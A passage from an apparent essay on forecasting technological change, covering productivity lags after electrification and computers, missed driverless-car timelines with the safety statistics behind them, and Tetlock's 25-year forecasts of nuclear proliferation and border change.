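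Other studies find that the gains came quickly. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) uses data on industries in individual US counties from 1890 to 1940. It compares industries that had needed different amounts of energy before electrification, in counties at different distances from early hydroelectric plants. Labour productivity rose quickly where electricity arrived, and the gains lasted. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron) uses data on individual North Carolina factories from 1905 to 1926, and finds that those that electrified raised their productivity and output relative to those that did not.

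These results are compatible with a late surge in the national figures, because a quick gain in each factory adds up slowly if few factories convert each year. But they change the explanation for the delay. If firms benefited soon after they electrified, the delay came mostly from slow adoption, and much less from the time adopters took to learn how to use the technology. Tracking adoption would then help a forecaster predict when the gains would come, whereas even wide adoption would be a poor guide if the delay came mostly from learning.

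### Solow's remark and three explanations

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." By one estimate that David cites, total factor productivity in the American private economy grew about 1.4% a year from 1929 to 1966, but only 0.04% a year from 1966 to 1989. Economists offered three main explanations for what became known as the Solow paradox.

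Some blamed the slowdown on measurement error. If inflation is overstated, output growth is understated, and an official commission concluded in the 1990s that US consumer price inflation was overstated by about 1.1 percentage points a year. But a constant error can't explain a slowdown, because it lowers measured growth both before and during it. Even if the error began only in 1966, which David thought extremely dubious, it would leave between 0.3 and 0.8 points of the 1.4-point slowdown unexplained. The shift towards services, whose output is hard to measure, explained at most 12% of the slowdown in labour productivity. David took the rapid turnover of products more seriously, since price indexes often miss the steep early fall in a new product's price. By his rough estimate, new products rose from 9% of an average supermarket's stock to 46% between the mid-1970s and 1992.

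Others thought that enthusiasts had oversold computers. The economist Daniel Sichel calculated that hardware and software added only about 0.26 percentage points a year to growth between 1987 and 1993, because they were still a small part of the economy. Critics also questioned how useful computers were. Owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price once support and training were included. Cheap general-purpose machines had also replaced word processors built for a single job, and a secretary writing a letter now had to deal with style sheets, file servers and backups.

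David favored the explanation that businesses were going through a slow transition, like the one factories had gone through. Computers provided 0.56% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, 4.9% in 1985 and 13.8% in 1990. When Solow made his remark, computers had therefore spread about as far as electric motors had in factories at the start of the century, when nobody could yet have seen a surge in productivity. David did not think the other two explanations were wrong. A transition can itself make output harder to measure, and some disappointment with early computers is to be expected during one.

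Productivity growth accelerated soon afterwards. By official figures, output per hour in American businesses grew by about 1.5% a year between the mid-1970s and the mid-1990s, and by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004. In May 1997 two sceptics, the economists Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt, published a paper called "Waiting for Godot", after the play in which Godot never comes. They warned of a long transition whose growing pains might not go away, but faster growth had already begun, so they expected the change later than it came.

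In 1990, David thought the history of electricity showed that it was too early to be disappointed by computers. He did not claim to forecast the later surge in productivity, and the history did not show that a surge had to come, or when. His position was defensible, but a few more years of slow growth could not have refuted it.

### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics count the wages paid for reorganising a business as a cost, but usually do not count the better-organised firm as something the workers have produced. David made this point in 2000. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed it into a model in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), named after a line that dips before it climbs.

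Imagine a firm with 100 workers who each make 10 units a year. It buys new computers and, for two years, assigns 10 workers to redesign its procedures and train everyone else. From the third year, all 100 are back at their normal jobs, and the new procedures let each make 11 units a year. For simplicity, the table leaves out the cost of the computers and values the redesign at what the 10 workers would otherwise have made.

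| Year | Workers making goods | Workers reorganising | Units made | Measured output per worker | Output per worker, counting the redesign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 900 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 900 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 1,100 | 11 | 11 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year, although nobody is working less effectively. In the third year it rises by 22%, when the real increase is 10%. Part of that 10% comes from the firm's investment in its new procedures, which is equivalent to 200 units. If the investment must earn 15% a year to cover wear and tear and a fair return, it accounts for 30 of the 100 extra units. Statisticians who don't know about the investment will credit all 100 to higher productivity, so they understate productivity growth early in the transition and overstate it later.

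Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official level, after correcting for unmeasured investment related to computer hardware and software. They inferred the size of this investment largely from the stock market, where investors valued computer-intensive firms at far more than the cost of their equipment. These valuations are reasonable evidence that such firms own something the accounts omit, but the estimate is too high if investors overvalued the firms.

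The J-curve is also easy to misuse. A firm that puts 10 workers on a useless software project will show the same dip in its first two years as the firm in the table. Falling productivity is therefore a sign of coming gains only if separate evidence shows that the spending is building something valuable.

### Adoption lags in other technologies and countries

Electricity and computers may be a hand-picked pair. David chose the dynamo after the computer had already disappointed people, and because the two histories looked alike. Many other technologies could be compared. David and Wright complain that lists of general-purpose technologies have grown to include lasers, the internet and the factory system, and worry that the concept is being applied too broadly. Two similar cases can show that a forty-year delay is possible, but not how common such delays are.

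Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied a much broader sample in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), covering 15 technologies in 166 countries over about two centuries. They defined the adoption lag as the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country, and estimated it from how the technology's use later grew. The average lag was 45 years, but steamships and motor ships took more than a century to reach the average country, and personal computers took about fifteen years.

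Newer technologies arrived faster, but part of the apparent improvement may come from the same censoring that hides late arrivals in collections of old forecasts. The data end in 2003, so a technology invented in the early 1970s could not show a lag of more than about thirty years, whereas steamships could show a lag of up to two centuries.

A shorter adoption lag also does not mean earlier productivity gains. Electric motors reached American factories almost as soon as they were practical, but the productivity surge took another forty years to arrive. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon technologies arrived, but falling further behind in how intensively people used them.

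Countries that start late can make the transition faster because they can copy what works. Britain built most of its national electricity grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Japan relied entirely on borrowed technology, and by 1930 its factories were more electrified than those in the United States. A forecaster who applied the American timetable to either country would have expected the change later than it came.

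### How the computer gains faded

The computer boom was short. Growth in output per hour across American business fell back to about 1.3% a year in the decade after 2005. The slowdown was sharper in manufacturing, where labour productivity grew by 3.8% a year between 1987 and 2005 but by only 0.4% a year between 2005 and 2023, according to ITIF's *US Manufacturing Labor Productivity Growth Has Stagnated* (2026). Productivity grew faster in the second period in just 2 of 27 industries, leather tanning and tobacco.

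The productivity surge from electrification also faded. David and Wright put total factor productivity growth in American manufacturing at 5.3% a year in the 1920s and a little under 2% from 1929 to 1937. Even the slower rate was far above the 0.2% of the decade before 1919, and they see the 1920s as the start of a period of high growth that lasted into the 1970s, which computers have not yet matched.

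The two gains also had different sources. Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues (2025) found in *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* that a few computer-related industries produced nearly all of the measured growth in manufacturing's total factor productivity since 1987, and also account for the decline in that growth after 2000. In the 1920s the gains had been spread across almost every kind of factory. Much of the later boom in manufacturing therefore came from getting better at making computers, which David's theory of slow reorganisation among computer users would not predict.

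Mismeasurement may explain part of the decline. Atalay and colleagues found that consumer price indexes show less inflation than the indexes statisticians use to calculate manufacturers' output, and estimated that official figures understate annual productivity growth in durable goods by 1.7 percentage points. But as with the slowdown before 1990, an error can explain a decline only if it has grown over time. Manufacturing figures also capture only part of the computer's effects, since shops, banks and offices use computers heavily and their output is harder to measure.

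## Driverless cars: many necessary steps and rare failures

Electric motors and computers worked for decades before they raised productivity much. Driverless cars were delayed at an earlier stage, because for years after the announced dates nobody had a car that could safely carry members of the public around a city without a driver. A car counts as driverless here only if nobody inside is responsible for driving. Companies also used "self-driving" for cars in which an employee (a "safety driver") sat ready to take over, or in which the owner had to keep watching the road.

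Companies and executives made these forecasts between 2012 and 2019. These are among the best-known forecasts, so they are probably bolder than the average one of the time.

| Date | Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people can experience self-driving cars within five years | Selected Phoenix residents rode with a safety driver from April 2017, and the general public rode without one from October 2020 |
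| August 2013 | Nissan | Commercially viable self-driving in several models by 2020 | Hands-off motorway driving in one Japanese model from 2019, with the driver still watching the road |
| August 2016 | Ford | A high-volume taxi with no steering wheel or pedals in 2021 | Ford never launched it, and its partner Argo AI closed in 2022 |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Self-driving cars provide most Lyft rides within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
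| October 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
| November 2017 | General Motors | Driverless taxis in big cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in June 2022, and GM stopped funding them in December 2024 |
| March 2018 | Waymo, Google's sister company | Up to 20,000 Jaguars within two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | Far short of both numbers even in 2026 |
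| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | A small service in Austin from June 2025, at first with an employee in the passenger seat |

Brin's forecast came closer than any of the others. It was right if "ordinary people" can mean a few hundred volunteers riding with a safety driver, and three years too early if it means anyone who wants a ride in a car with no driver.

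Some forecasts were too pessimistic. In 2004 the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across traffic as an example of a task that would be very hard to program, and Google's prototypes were driving on public roads within about five years. On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who was trying to correct the hype, predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even within a restricted area. In June 2024 Waymo opened a very similar service to everyone in San Francisco. Most passengers would say it meets Brooks's description, though a strict judge might not, because the cars sometimes stop round the corner from the requested address and call on remote staff for help.

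### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, runs driverless taxis in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. MATR's *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (2026) reported that Waymo had over 4,000 vehicles and gave more than 500,000 rides a week in September 2026. That is perhaps 75,000 rides a day, compared with the million a day that Waymo suggested in 2018.

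The most reliable figures come from California's regulator. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September, 50% more than a year earlier. But weekly rides were only about 8% higher than in April, and the cars had no passenger for 47.9% of their miles in the third quarter.

Even forecasts made after Waymo's service was working have set dates that were too early. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reported that weekly rides had grown from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, doubling every five months, and suggested that they could reach a million by early 2026 at the same rate. The arithmetic was correct, but growth slowed, as it did in the electrification of factories.

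Waymo's competitors Motional and Amazon's Zoox also run paid driverless services in Las Vegas, while Tesla's cars in San Francisco still carry an operator, according to Robocab Radar's *Driverless taxis in Los Angeles* (2026). Apollo Go, run by the Chinese company Baidu, had a presence in 30 cities by October 2026 and had covered more than 390 million kilometres, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, a report on Baidu's quarterly results. Not all of those cities have a driverless service. Apollo Go carries passengers without a driver in Shenzhen and Dubai, but it was still testing in London.

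People now pay for driverless taxis and keep using them, but the taxis have not yet changed how a country travels. Waymo drove about 50 million driverless miles in the second quarter of 2026, or 200 million a year at that pace, while Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year. The business also loses money. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the division of Alphabet that includes Waymo took in $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 and lost $2.05 billion.

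The safety data are much better than the finances. Waymo compares its crashes over 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. It counts 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58) and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. The reduction was largest at intersections (15 injury crashes instead of 404) and smaller for rear-end collisions (88 instead of 169), many of which a careful driver can do little to prevent.

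Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, and some of its choices affect it. It raises the human rate for all injury crashes to allow for the 32% that are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. An outside study of roughly 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. The larger limitation is that the cars keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways.

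### Many conditions and many steps

Ford's taxi needed many things to be true at once by 2021. The software had to cope with city traffic, the sensors had to be cheap enough, a factory had to be ready, regulators had to accept a car without a steering wheel, and passengers had to want it. Suppose there are ten such conditions, each with an 80% chance of holding by the deadline. If they are independent, the chance that all ten hold is

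0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

or 11%. Every item on the list looks likely and the whole is very unlikely. For even odds of success, each condition would need a probability of about 93%.

Real conditions are rarely independent. A breakthrough in machine vision improves the software and makes the regulator's decision easier. Suppose a good decade and a bad decade are equally likely, and each condition has a 95% chance of holding in the good one and a 65% chance in the bad one. Each condition still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance that all ten hold is (0.95^10 + 0.65^10) / 2, or about 31%. If the conditions always held or failed together, it would be 80%. A forecaster who multiplies the ten probabilities as if they were independent can therefore be too pessimistic by a factor of three or more.

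The list of conditions may also be wrong. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls one misuse of this arithmetic the "multiple-stage fallacy": someone divides an event into many stages, gives none of them a very high probability, and ignores other routes to the same result. Waymo found other routes by keeping the steering wheel, starting in the sunny suburbs of Phoenix, avoiding freeways and accepting expensive sensors. Ford had tied its promise to a new vehicle and high volume from the start. The arithmetic explains Ford's failure better than Waymo's delay, because Waymo had already dropped several of the conditions.

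Waymo's delay seems to have come from a series of steps, each of which had to wait for the one before. In Phoenix, the company began carrying selected riders in cars with safety drivers in April 2017, tested cars with nobody at the wheel later that year, started charging riders in December 2018, and opened the driverless service to the public in October 2020.

People who plan a series of steps often add up the typical time for each. This gives too short a total, because a step can't take less than no time but can take many times longer than usual. Take ten steps, each with a median of one year, whose durations follow a lognormal curve with a spread (σ) of 0.8. Half of the steps will take less than a year, but about one in six will take more than 2.2 years. The average for one step is

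e^(σ²/2) = e^0.32 ≈ 1.38 years

so ten steps take 13.8 years on average, not ten. The chance of finishing within ten years is only about one in six, even though the planner was right about the typical length of every step.

An overrun of 38% is the right order of magnitude for Brin, who predicted five years when the actual time was eight. It is far too small for Musk, who predicted one year in 2019, when it took six for even a small supervised service to begin. The model also can't account for companies that gave up, because in it every step eventually ends.

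Steps can take less time with practice. Waymo opened in Dallas to people on a waiting list in February 2026 and to everyone in August. Waymo's *From the road* (2026) describes driverless freeway testing there as the last step before freeway rides. In San Diego and Tampa, Waymo started paid service on 1 September and opened it to everyone six weeks later. A forecast based on the Phoenix timetable would have put these launches years too late.

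### Rare failures

In July 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University travelled from Pittsburgh towards San Diego in a minivan whose computer steered for 98% of the 2,849 miles. The researchers worked the accelerator and the brake. A demonstration like this shows that a car can handle common situations, but a driverless taxi also has to handle rare ones, such as a mattress on the road or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and some that no engineer has thought of.

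We can estimate how much driving would show that a driverless car is safe. If failures happen independently at a rate of p per mile, the chance of driving N miles without one is about e^(−pN), which falls to 5% when pN is about 3. So if a car drives N miles without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/N per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

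Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or one every 265,000 miles. A prototype that drives 10,000 miles without a crash will seem flawless to its passengers, but this record shows only that its rate is probably below 300 per million miles, which is about 80 times the human rate.

Deaths are even rarer. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to do this. Showing that the cars were 20% better than human drivers, if deaths occurred at a realistic rate, would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years with the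 same fleet.

Waymo has now driven 271 million miles, almost exactly the smaller distance, but its record on deaths still proves little. At the national rate we would expect about three deaths over that distance, so a total slightly above or below three could easily be chance. Crashes involving its cars have killed people, including one person in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo. The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger, because 3 crashes when 58 were expected can't plausibly be chance.

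The RAND figures would have been a poor forecast of when the service would start. When Waymo opened to the public in Phoenix, its cars there had driven only about 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel. The company relied on millions of miles with safety drivers, on simulation and on engineering arguments. Kalra and Paddock had concluded that developers would need methods other than test driving. Waymo's cars also get remote help with some hard cases, and Hubbard counts about four such stops per 100 rides in California.

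Rare cases still cause trouble after launch. In October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise driverless taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of withholding information. GM, Cruise's owner, closed the taxi business fourteen months later.

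Waymo has an excellent record on city streets, but its cars have trouble with roadworks on freeways. It had tested them on California's highways for years before it offered freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Waymo stopped the rides in May 2026 and then reported that its cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. It resumed the rides in the summer, but on 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed section of Route 101. Nobody was hurt. Six days later the state banned Waymo from freeways until it can prove that its cars recognise construction zones and emergency vehicles, and Waymo restricted freeway rides in its other markets too.

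Andrej Karpathy, who ran Tesla's Autopilot team until 2022, said in 2025 that each extra "nine" of reliability takes about the same amount of work. If he is right, and a taxi has to succeed 99.9999% of the time, a demonstration that succeeds 90% of the time may look almost finished after a sixth of the work. This seems to be the best single explanation of the delay. It explains why impressive prototypes misled both the companies and outsiders with nothing to sell, and why Waymo took almost three years to go from its first tests with an empty driver's seat to a public service. But it doesn't explain why anyone chose dates as early as 2019 or 2020, when engineers already knew that rare cases were the hard part.

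### The planning fallacy

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction* (1979). They distinguished information about the particular case from information about how similar cases had turned out. Kahneman later called these the inside view and the outside view. Planners who take the inside view imagine the steps to completion and add up the time. They leave out most of the ways things could go wrong because each one is improbable. Planners who take the outside view start from the base rate for similar cases.

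Kahneman's own example is a group writing a school curriculum in Israel. Its members, including an expert on curricula, expected to need about two more years. But when Kahneman asked about comparable groups, the expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The group carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured the error by asking 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis when they would submit it. On average, the students predicted 34 days and took 56. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. The students also predicted when they would submit if everything went as badly as it possibly could. Those predictions averaged 49 days, and fewer than half of the students finished by their own worst-case date.

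In their other experiments, people who predicted how long someone else would take did not show this optimism. When people thought aloud about their own tasks, they mostly described their plans and seldom mentioned past delays. The bias disappeared when the researchers made people connect their past experience to the current task.

Google's engineers could have taken an outside view in 2012, though not a good one. At the 1939 World's Fair, General Motors had shown visitors automated highways for 1960, and the minivan had crossed the country 17 years earlier without leading to a product. But those projects had far weaker computers and sensors, so the engineers could reasonably have said that their case was different. The students' overrun of about 64% is close to Brin's, but this may be a coincidence, since a thesis has a known end, unlike a driverless car at the time.

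The planning fallacy fits the repeated misses well, because people who make this error treat each past delay as a one-off. It fits outsiders' forecasts less well. Journalists and investors were predicting other people's work, so we would expect them to have been more cautious, unless they were repeating the dates that companies gave them.

### Why companies announce early dates

Companies had reasons to give early dates whatever they believed. Early dates attract investors and engineers and may discourage rivals. Musk predicted a million robotaxis at an event for investors on 22 April 2019, and within two weeks Tesla raised more than $2 billion. Tesla also sold customers a "full self-driving" option years before the software existed. Many of those customers were still waiting for it in late 2026, when Musk told shareholders that a hardware bug limited the memory bandwidth of a computer in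 about 4 million older Teslas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Self-driving & robotaxis*.

Companies' private forecasts would help to show whether their public ones were promotion or honest optimism, since only public forecasts bring in money. In March 2021 Tesla's director of Autopilot software told California officials that Musk's public timetable "does not match engineering reality", according to the officials' memo. At least some of Tesla's engineers therefore did not share the chief executive's view, though he may still have believed it.

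Promotion is a weaker explanation for General Motors, which spent more than $10 billion on Cruise. If it had only wanted to raise its share price, it could have made the same announcement for much less. This spending suggests that its managers believed their published date was roughly right, and that the planning fallacy and the difficulty of rare cases misled them.

Early dates can also dominate public discussion when nobody is biased or dishonest. Suppose ten companies each estimate the arrival date, with independent errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of three years. The earliest of the ten estimates will on average be 4.6 years too early. If reporters quote the company with the earliest date and the more cautious companies say nothing, the public will hear only that estimate.

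## Nuclear proliferation and national borders: expert forecasts tested after 25 years

Most of the driverless-car forecasts came from people with a product to sell, and almost none included a probability. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting political forecasts in the 1980s, he avoided both problems by promising the forecasters anonymity and having them state probabilities.

### Expert Political Judgment

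Tetlock reported the main results in a 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*. Over about two decades, 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living gave him more than 80,000 probabilities. A typical question concerned events one to five years ahead and had three possible answers, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same. Participants answered questions about their own speciality and about parts of the world they knew mainly from the news.

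Tetlock compared the experts with Berkeley students who had read a short briefing, and with simple rules, such as always predicting the base rate. He also compared them with an imaginary chimpanzee throwing darts, which amounts to giving each of three outcomes a one-in-three chance.

The experts easily beat the students. But specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than experts from other fields, and they had trouble beating the base rate on changes of leader, changes of policy and economic indicators. Accuracy fell as forecasts extended further into the future. Style of thinking mattered more than credentials. "Hedgehogs", who explained most events with one big theory, did worse than "foxes", who combined many smaller ideas and were readier to admit doubt.

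In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues complain that reviewers of Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. They reject the conclusion, which many people drew from the book, that experts are no better than dart-throwing chimps, though Tetlock had encouraged it by making the joke himself.

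Experts can know much more than the chimp and still only tie with it, or even lose, if they are overconfident. Suppose an expert's favourite among three outcomes happens 55% of the time, compared with 33% for a random pick. If the expert always gives the favourite 90% and the others 5% each, the Brier score (lower is better), averaged over the three outcomes, is 0.26, while the chimp scores 0.22. An expert with the same knowledge who gave the favourite 55% would score 0.20 and beat the chimp.

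### Forecasts from 1988 and 1997

The book could not show whether anyone can forecast more than five years ahead, because almost all of its questions had shorter horizons. But Tetlock had asked a few people some longer-range questions as a side project, and by 2022 he could score their forecasts after 25 years.

In 1988 he gave 13 people a list of 21 candidates and asked how likely each was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he gave 34 people a similar list and added 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. People counted as experts if they said the subject was a large part of their work. The 1988 group included 4 nuclear experts, and the 1997 group included 11 nuclear experts and 9 border experts.

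Tetlock and colleagues wanted questions that were neither trivial nor hopeless, so they left out countries like Iceland and chose ones that had a weapons programme, had given one up or could plausibly start one. After 25 years, the answer to 5 of the 42 proliferation questions (12%) was yes. Those five questions covered only three countries. Pakistan (which tested in 1998) and North Korea (2006) were on both lists, and India (1998) was only on the first. India had already set off a nuclear device in 1974, so its question was whether it would openly become a nuclear power.

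The event asked about happened in 9 of the 40 questions on borders (23%). Three of these events involved Ethiopia, two Russia and two Serbia, so they were not nine separate surprises. One of the nine is a secession from Ethiopia, which is puzzling because Eritrea had already become independent in 1993.

The table gives the Brier scores. The base-rate forecast has an unfair advantage because it uses the actual frequency of change in each period, which nobody could have known beforehand.

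| Subject | Years ahead | Came true | No-change forecast | Base-rate forecast | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
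| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The nuclear experts averaged 0.034 over the three horizons, and the non-experts averaged 0.057. On borders, the experts scored 0.097 and the non-experts 0.092, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

At five years, the nuclear experts only matched the no-change forecast, because almost nothing had happened yet. At 25 years, their error was less than half that of the no-change forecast, which is surprising if one expects expertise to help only in the short run.

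A Brier score can be split into parts that show where the experts' advantage came from:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the base rate, and measures how hard the questions are for someone who knows only that rate. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that don't. The nuclear experts' Brier score was 0.002 (calibration error) + 0.078 (uncertainty) − 0.046 (resolution) = 0.034. The non-experts were almost as well calibrated, with an error of 0.003, but their resolution was only 0.023. So the experts' main advantage was knowing which countries to worry about. Over 25 years, they gave an average chance of 72% to the nuclear tests that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while the non-experts gave 52% and 13%.

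In 1997, one forecaster explained that many states could build a bomb but that strong forces deterred them. The forecaster thought that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers, and that North Korea was five to ten years away. North Korea tested a bomb nine years later. Tetlock and colleagues suspect that a short checklist could reproduce such judgements. It would cover whether a country has an active weapons programme, whether it fears for its existence, whether an ally could reassure it, and whether threats or rewards could make it stop.

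As forecasts looked further ahead, Brier scores for borders rose by about 0.005 a year, 2.5 times the rate for nuclear weapons. A likely reason is that a border can move after a sudden war or the collapse of a government, while a bomb needs years of engineering that outsiders can often detect. The higher frequency of border changes doesn't fully explain the difference, because the error of the base-rate forecast rose by the same 0.08 on both subjects between the 5-year and 25-year questions. Experts had given the border changes that happened within 25 years an average chance of only 37%, slightly less than the non-experts' 41%.

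### Too much proliferation, too little border change

Over 25 years, forecasters overestimated the chance of nuclear proliferation by about 6 percentage points on average, a large error given that the answer was yes for only 12% of the questions. Experts overestimated it by 4 points and non-experts by 6. On borders, both groups' forecasts were about 3 points too low on average.

Nuclear experts gave fewer false alarms than non-experts. When experts put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts. Tetlock and colleagues had suspected that the experts would exaggerate the danger, since doing so makes their work look important.

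The 1997 forecasters expected too much nuclear proliferation and too little border change, which counts against the idea that change always takes longer than expected. A researcher who studied only one of these topics would find a bias that the other contradicts. Neither error is large, since the ten-year nuclear forecasts had no average bias and the underestimate of border change is statistically clearest at five years.

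Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in their data. There were very few experts, and they classified themselves. They guessed quickly, at about one country a minute. They could only choose probabilities in steps of 10 percentage points, which is far too coarse for rare events, and 65% of all answers were zero. The questions were fairly easy and covered a fairly calm period. Because so few countries tested a bomb, forecasters who happened to be right about Pakistan and North Korea would look skilled in both rounds.

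### How risk adds up over time

Long-range forecasts of rare events depend on how people turn a small yearly risk into a risk over decades. If an event has a constant hazard rate of f a year, the chance that it has not happened after T years is (1 − f)^T, so the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − f)^T

If the chance of nuclear war is 1% each year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Adding up the yearly risks gives 100%. Someone who averages them instead gets 1%, and will see little reason to worry about a war that is more likely than not to happen.

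Forecasters in 1988 and 1997 did better than either shortcut, but most of them raised their probabilities too little for longer periods. By the formula, a 20% chance that a country goes nuclear within five years implies a 36% chance within ten years and 67% within 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that people who gave a five-year figure of 10% or more usually gave lower long-range figures than the formula implies. Nuclear experts came closest to the formula.

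The averages for nuclear war, which Tetlock asked about only in 1997, show the same contrast. The table compares them with the values the formula gives if each group's ten-year figure is correct and the risk stays constant.

| Years ahead | Nuclear experts | Formula | Non-experts | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| 25 | 11% | 12% | 18% | 29% |
| 50 | 29% | 23% | 30% | 50% |
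| 100 | 40% | 40% | 42% | 75% |

The experts' estimates were close to the formula throughout. The non-experts began with a much higher risk but raised their estimates far too slowly, so their figure for the century was almost the same as the experts'.

But a forecast that falls short of the formula isn't always a mistake. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that a country is determined to build a bomb, and otherwise it will never try. If it is determined, it has a 40% chance of succeeding in each five-year period. The five-year risk is then 20%, but the 25-year risk is half of 1 − 0.6^5, or 46%, rather than 67%, because each year without a bomb makes it more likely that the country was never trying. Averaging the forecasts of people who disagree has the same effect, so part of the non-experts' shortfall may reflect disagreement among them. The coarse scale also distorts the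 comparison, because a forecaster who thought the five-year risk was 4% had to round it down to zero but could then correctly say 20% for 25 years.

### Sceptics and meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues describe two schools of thought about forecasts like these. Radical sceptics think long-range political forecasting is futile. Their best argument is that small accidents can change the course of history, and nobody can measure the world precisely enough to predict them. Nor can anyone tell whether other forces will then correct the change or amplify it. Radical sceptics would therefore attribute a good 25-year forecasting record to luck.

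Moderate meliorists think that forecasters can predict some things and can get better at it. They argue that many political systems are more stable than sceptics suppose. An engineer can't say when a house will slide down a hill, but can say that the risk is higher if the slope is steep and the foundations are shallow. Meliorists think that an expert on nuclear weapons can judge countries in much the same way.

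Both schools can explain away results they dislike. Sceptics can call any success an exception or say that the questions were too easy. Meliorists can blame failures on poor questions, small samples, badly chosen forecasters or an immature science. For example, they could say that the border experts did poorly because they had to answer in a hurry, although the non-experts and the nuclear experts also had to answer in a hurry.

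The sceptics' complaint about easy questions is partly fair, since anyone who read a good newspaper in 1997 could have ruled out a Swedish bomb. Tetlock and colleagues reply that the nuclear experts still did better when only the countries that went nuclear counted as hard cases. But that test would also reward someone who predicted that every country would go nuclear. A better test adds countries that caused concern but never tested a bomb, such as Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. The experts did better on that test too.

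Tetlock and colleagues want sceptics and meliorists to bet on the results of future studies, so that neither side can make excuses. They measure the advantage of expertise as the average gap between the scores of non-experts and experts, divided by the standard deviation of that gap. For forecasts beyond five years, a sceptic might predict an advantage of zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while a meliorist might predict 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The nuclear experts' advantage was 0.40.

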